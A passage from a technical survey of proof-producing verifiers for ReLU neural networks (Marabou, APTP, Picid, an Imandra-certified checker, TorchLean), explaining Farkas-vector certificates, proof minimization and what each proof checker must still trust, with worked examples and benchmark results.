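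ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output can differ from the output in exact real arithmetic, which is what most verifiers analyze. Fixing the version and hardware makes the verdict reproducible, but another implementation could give a different verdict on the same input. A false proof caused by rounding is still accepted unless another tool finds an input whose output in ONNX Runtime violates the specification exactly.

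## Who checks the proof, and what must the checker trust?

When a verifier finds a violation, it returns the input that causes it, and anyone can confirm the result by running the network on that input. If the verifier concludes that no violation exists, it usually returns only the verdict, so users have to trust the whole program. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) puts the size of leading tools such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT at about 20,000 lines of code each.

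A proof-producing verifier writes out evidence for its verdict, and a much smaller program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects that evidence without repeating the search. Existing designs differ mainly in how much the verifier writes down. A detailed proof takes a lot of memory, but a sparse one leaves the checker more to recompute, which may require a large solver.

### Weights on the equations

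Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proofs to the verifier Marabou, which solves linear programs as it splits neurons into cases. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that produced them. Marabou writes each linear program as a list of equations, together with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. For the small network, the equations are

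$$
\begin{aligned}
x_1 + x_2 - s_1 &= 0, & \qquad s_1 + a_1 - z_1 &= 0, \\
x_1 - x_2 - s_2 &= 0, & \qquad s_2 + a_2 - z_2 &= 0, \\
z_1 + z_2 - f &= 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The extra variable $a_k = z_k - s_k$ is never negative, and it is zero when the neuron is on. Interval arithmetic gives the limits $-2 \le s_k \le 2$ and $0 \le z_k \le 2$. To prove $f \le 2.5$, Marabou adds the limit $f \ge 2.5$ and looks for a contradiction. A split only changes limits. The off case sets $s_k \le 0$ and $z_k = 0$, and the on case sets $s_k \ge 0$ and $a_k = 0$.

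Each leaf of the proof tree stores a Farkas vector with one weight, of either sign, for every equation. The weighted sum of the equations must equal zero for any real computation. If the largest value that the sum can take within the limits is negative, no computation fits the case. The three leaves from the branch-and-bound section now look like this:

| Leaf | Equations with weight 1 | Weighted sum | Largest value |
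|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 \le 0$ | last one only | $z_1 + z_2 - f$ | $0 + 2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ |
| $s_1 \ge 0$, $s_2 \ge 0$ | all five | $2x_1 + a_1 + a_2 - f$ | $2 + 0 + 0 - 2.5 = -0.5$ |
| $s_1 \ge 0$, $s_2 \le 0$ | last one only | $z_1 + z_2 - f$ | $2 + 0 - 2.5 = -0.5$ |

Marabou does not need to store weights for the limits, because the sign of each coefficient in the sum shows which limit to use. The checker also does not test whether the variables cancel exactly. If a variable fails to cancel, the checker uses its worst value, so the format already includes the last section's repair for inexact multipliers. For example, if rounding changes the weight on the first equation in the middle leaf from 1 to 0.98, the largest value rises from −0.5 to −0.46, which is still a contradiction.

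### Proving the limits

Marabou also tightens limits during the search, often thousands of times in one run. It keeps only one vector for each variable's current upper limit and one for its current lower limit, because saving a proof for every new limit would take too much memory and many of these limits never contribute to a contradiction. When Marabou uses an equation to tighten a limit, it combines that equation with the vectors of the limits it used. The new vector proves the new limit directly from the limits set by the original query and the splits.

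In the middle leaf, for example, the first equation gives $s_1 \le 2$. The equation for $z_1$ then gives $z_1 \le 2$, and the vector for this limit represents the sum of the two equations. The same steps give $z_2 \le 2$, and the last equation then gives $f \le 4$. The vector for this limit on $f$ combines all five equations. Their sum is $f = 2x_1 + a_1 + a_2$, which proves the tighter limit $f \le 2$ because $x_2$ cancels.

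Some tightenings depend on the ReLU itself, so no weighted sum of equations can prove them. For instance, if $s \le -0.5$, then $z = 0$. Marabou records such a step as a lemma containing a vector that proves the limit on $s$ and the name of the rule used to derive the limit on $z$. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

The checker walks through the proof tree. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the on and off cases of a ReLU in the query and updates the limits. It checks every lemma against its rule, and at each leaf it computes the weighted sum and its largest value. None of this requires division, which helps limit rounding errors.

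Isac and colleagues tested the system on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou proved 113. The checker rejected 77 of the more than 1.46 million leaves in these proofs, and every leaf passed in 97 of the 113 queries. The researchers gave the rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each of them in under 20 seconds. This confirmed Marabou's verdicts on the other 16 queries, even though their certificates contained errors.

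Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than finding them. The experiments left out several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because proof production did not yet support them, so the 5.7% excludes the slowdown from omitting those methods. Marabou's preprocessing still ran, but the proofs cover only the steps after it.

### Deleting what the proof does not use

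The lemmas make these proofs very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 302,021 vectors per ACAS Xu proof. Each vector has a weight for every equation, and an ACAS Xu network has about 600 equations, so an average proof could contain up to about 180 million numbers, though many may be zero.

The method works backwards from each leaf. The signs in the weighted sum show which limits the contradiction uses. If one of those limits came from a lemma, the method marks the lemma as needed and examines its vector in the same way. When the search leaves the part of the tree where a lemma applies, the method deletes the lemma if it is still unmarked. This deletion accounts for most of the savings.

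A further step removes lemmas that the proof does not need. The sum in the first leaf above is at most −0.5, but any negative upper bound is enough. Suppose a lemma had lowered the upper limit on $z_2$ from 2.3 to 2. Without it, the sum would be at most −0.2, so the leaf does not need the lemma. The method sorts lemmas by how much each one contributes, or by how many other lemmas each one relies on, and drops as many as it can while keeping the upper bound negative.

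The printed algorithm also allows the dropped contributions to equal the slack exactly. At a leaf, the largest value would then be zero, which is not a contradiction. This error cannot make a false proof pass, because the checker examines the shortened proof and would reject it.

The table shows averages for the version that takes the lemmas' own dependencies into account.

| Benchmark | Vectors, before → after | Checking time in seconds, before → after | Change in verification time |
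|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 → 8.2 | +8.4% |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 → 2.8 | +20.2% |
| Digit images | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 → 365 | +10.0% |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 → 1.0 | +8.1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 → 0.11 | +7.3% |
| Network with other activations | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −1.4% |

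This made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by about 30% to 88%. On the digit images, checking the original proofs had taken longer than the verification.

Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. The version that marked the needed lemmas but skipped the slack step never ran out of memory and solved 151. The two versions that also used slack produced smaller proofs but solved fewer queries, 148 and 140.

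### A checker with a proof of its own

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have bugs or make rounding errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement and proves it correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the code that runs is the same code that the proof covers. The new checker also computes with exact numbers.

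The checker's soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query has no solution. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easy direction of Farkas's lemma, that a valid vector rules out a solution. At a split, it shows that any solution of the parent problem also solves at least one of the two branches. Soundness does not require the harder direction, that a suitable vector exists whenever there is no solution, because the checker rejects a proof tree if a vector is missing.

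The paper's printed lemma about ReLU splits has a mistake. When the ReLU is on, the lemma sets the upper limit of $s$ to zero instead of the lower limit, which would exclude every positive $s$. The printed code sets the correct limit. Readers can easily miss an error like this, but a theorem prover would reject any proof of the false version.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 276 queries about vehicle collisions and 180 about robot navigation, using networks with 137 and 32 ReLUs and proofs smaller than 5 megabytes. It accepted every proof. The average times in seconds were:

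| | Marabou finds the proof | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The verified checker therefore takes almost five times as long as the original search and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the two main causes are exact arithmetic and storing vectors as linked lists, which are easy to reason about but slow to read.

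The proof of correctness does not cover the ReLU lemmas. The team implemented the lemma rules in Imandra but has not proved them sound, and turned the lemmas off in Marabou for the experiments. Marabou needs these lemmas for larger networks, so the strongest guarantee is currently limited to small ones. The theorem also starts from the equations and bounds that Marabou provides, without showing that they describe the intended network and specification.

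### Storing only the cases

Duong and colleagues store much less. Their format, APTP, lists only the on/off decisions that lead to each leaf. For the small network and the specification $f \le 2.5$, the three entries would be "neuron 1 off", "both neurons on" and "neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off". The file contains no multipliers, and the checker reads the network's weights from the original model file.

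The checker must therefore prove independently that each leaf is impossible. It encodes the leaf as an integer program, in which neurons that the tree has not decided can still be on or off, and uses Gurobi to check whether a solution exists. This encoding is exact, so the checker does not need information about the relaxation or cuts the verifier used. With small changes, any verifier that splits neurons can produce an APTP file.

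But the leaves can be hard problems, with an average of 414 undecided neurons in proofs from α,β-CROWN and 601 in proofs from NeuralSAT. In the extreme case, a tree with one leaf is a valid proof of any true specification, and checking it means solving the whole verification problem. The checker reduces the work by finding stable neurons and by testing whether a parent case is already impossible, which lets it skip the other branches. These two steps let it solve 46% more problems.

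Duong and colleagues tested the APTP checker on 400 problems, made up of 25 true properties for each of 16 networks with 64 to 3,920 neurons. Within 1,000 seconds per problem, NeuralSAT and the APTP checker proved and checked 363. Marabou and its own checker completed 70, only one of them on a convolutional network. Part of this gap comes from the verifiers, not the checkers. In other runs with different settings of NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the APTP checker confirmed 93.7% to 99.4% of the proofs.

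The conference slides compare the checkers more directly, on 54 problems that Marabou had verified. Both were quick on typical problems, with medians of 3 seconds for APTP and 4 for Marabou. Marabou's checker was much slower on hard ones, which raised its mean to 204 seconds and its maximum to 785, compared with 9 and 38 for APTP. (The slide swaps the labels for mean and median.) So solving each leaf again can be faster than checking a long, detailed proof.

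The disadvantage is that the checker depends on Gurobi being right, and Gurobi computes in floating point. If Gurobi wrongly reports that a leaf is impossible, the checker accepts a false proof. The paper suggests using several solvers to guard against this. Its argument that the checker is correct assumes a correct solver. The team tested the code with CrossHair, a tool that explores a program's possible paths, but only on a simplified version in which a made-up condition replaced Gurobi's answer. CrossHair confirmed 58 paths and then reached its time limit without an overall verdict.

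### Proofs in a standard format

*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) returns to detailed proofs, written in Alethe, a format that general-purpose logic solvers already use. Existing checkers can read Alethe. One of them, Carcara, is independent and uses exact arithmetic, but nobody has formally proved it correct.

Picid combines Marabou with a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. Here, each value records whether a neuron is on or off. When Marabou refutes a case, Picid uses the Farkas vector to identify which decisions the contradiction depends on, and turns them into a new clause.

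The last leaf in the table above shows how this helps. Its path has neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, but the sum $z_1 + z_2 - f$ uses only $z_2 = 0$ and the original limit $z_1 \le 2$. Having neuron 2 off is therefore enough for a contradiction, so the search never has to consider cases with neuron 2 off again. The other two leaves show that neuron 1 must be on and that the neurons cannot both be on. No assignment satisfies all three clauses, which completes the proof.

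On a single core, Picid proved 568 of the queries in four benchmarks, while Marabou proved 462. Picid's average times on true specifications were 2.5 to 6 times shorter than Marabou's. Checking was sometimes slower than solving. On sentence classification, Picid took 19 seconds on average to solve a query, and Carcara took 50 to check the proof.

According to the paper's table, Carcara finished checking 514 of the single-core proofs and accepted 510, or 99.2%, although the paper reports that more than 99.9% were valid. Another 54 verdicts have no completed check, either because preprocessing settled the query without a proof or because Carcara ran out of time or memory.

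Carcara rejected one of the other four proofs. The remaining three contain holes, which are steps that Picid marks as unproved when its own test of a Farkas vector fails. For one query in the experiments, Marabou found a real violation, but Picid reported that none existed. The holes in Picid's proof showed which cases could have contained the error. A proof with holes should therefore not count as a proof until another solver has filled them.

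### Do the fastest verifiers write out their multipliers?

As Troxell and colleagues note, α,β-CROWN builds a dual certificate at each node of its search, so the multipliers are in the graphics processor's memory while the verifier runs. But no published version appears to save them as a proof. The version that Duong and colleagues adapted writes only the tree of cases, so Gurobi has to prove every leaf from scratch.

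Storage does not seem to be the main obstacle. As an earlier section explained, a checker can recompute the other weights from the slopes $\alpha$, the split multipliers $\beta$ and the pre-activation bounds. The slopes for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network take at most 1,200 bytes per bound in single precision. If half of the 7.2 million subproblems that α,β-CROWN examined on that benchmark were leaves, their slopes would take about 4 gigabytes. The checker would need only one backward pass per leaf, with safe rounding, whereas the verifier may have taken many gradient steps.

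This estimate assumes that all leaves share the pre-activation bounds from the start of the search. If a verifier recomputes those bounds for each case, the proof must also justify the new bounds, which requires more slopes and a longer chain of passes. The verifier would also have to keep multipliers for settled cases, which it now discards.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format in which solvers export their multipliers as fractions and attach a separate certificate to each step that tightens a bound. Equivalent certificates are rewritten in a standard form to keep the logs compact. Long fractions could still make exact checking slow.

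### Proving a smaller network instead

Another way to shorten a proof is to replace the network with a smaller one that covers all its behaviour. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides such a proof into two parts. The first part, which an existing proof-producing verifier can supply, shows that the specification holds for the smaller network. The second shows that every output of the original network is also a possible output of the smaller one.

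CORA, a verification toolbox, builds the smaller network by merging neurons with similar ranges. It removes the merged neurons and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything they could have contributed. If we remove neuron 1 from the small network in this way, the output becomes $z_2$ plus any number in $[0, 2]$. This proves $f \le 4$ but not $f \le 3.5$, so the method would have to restore the neuron and try again for the tighter specification.

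The procedure first searches, without producing proofs, for a smaller network that satisfies the specification, and runs the proof-producing verifier only after finding one. Elboher and colleagues leave implementation and evaluation to future work, so nobody yet knows how much shorter the proofs would be.

### What is left to trust

| Design | What the verifier stores | What the checker does | What must still be right |
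|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | tree, and a vector for every leaf and lemma | adds up equations in floating point | preprocessing, the query, the C++ checker, its rounding and its ReLU rules |
| Imandra checker | tree, and a vector for every leaf | adds up equations exactly | preprocessing, the query, Imandra |
| APTP | tree only | solves every leaf again in floating point | Gurobi, the Python checker, its translation of the network and property |
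| Picid with Carcara | every logical and arithmetic step | checks each step exactly | preprocessing, the query, Carcara |

All four designs depend on a correct query, because a flawless proof can still concern the wrong network or property. Picid, for example, cannot yet handle a specification with several alternative violations, so the researchers split each digit-recognition property into nine queries, one for each wrong class. Someone still has to confirm that all nine proofs are present and that each covers the intended class. A faulty preliminary step, like the one Troxell and colleagues found, could drop all but one of the classes. A checker could then accept a proof that began after that step without detecting the omission.

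Errors can also enter when a network moves from one program to another. Developers usually train a network in PyTorch, export it to a standard file format and give that file to the verifier. The export may record only the operations from one run, and programs may interpret details such as padding differently. All of these proofs assume the network computes with exact real numbers, so they need the error terms from the last section before they apply to a device that rounds.

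*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses the translation problem by defining the network inside the proof assistant Lean. The same definition is used to run the network, compute its gradients and check bounds on its outputs. Outside verifiers can supply CROWN-style certificates, and Lean checks them against this definition, so the verifiers do not need to be trusted. The definition also specifies the meaning of every operation, in exact or rounded arithmetic. However, the fast routines that run the network on a graphics processor remain outside the proof, and TorchLean labels them as such. Fuller checks of dual feasibility are still only planned.
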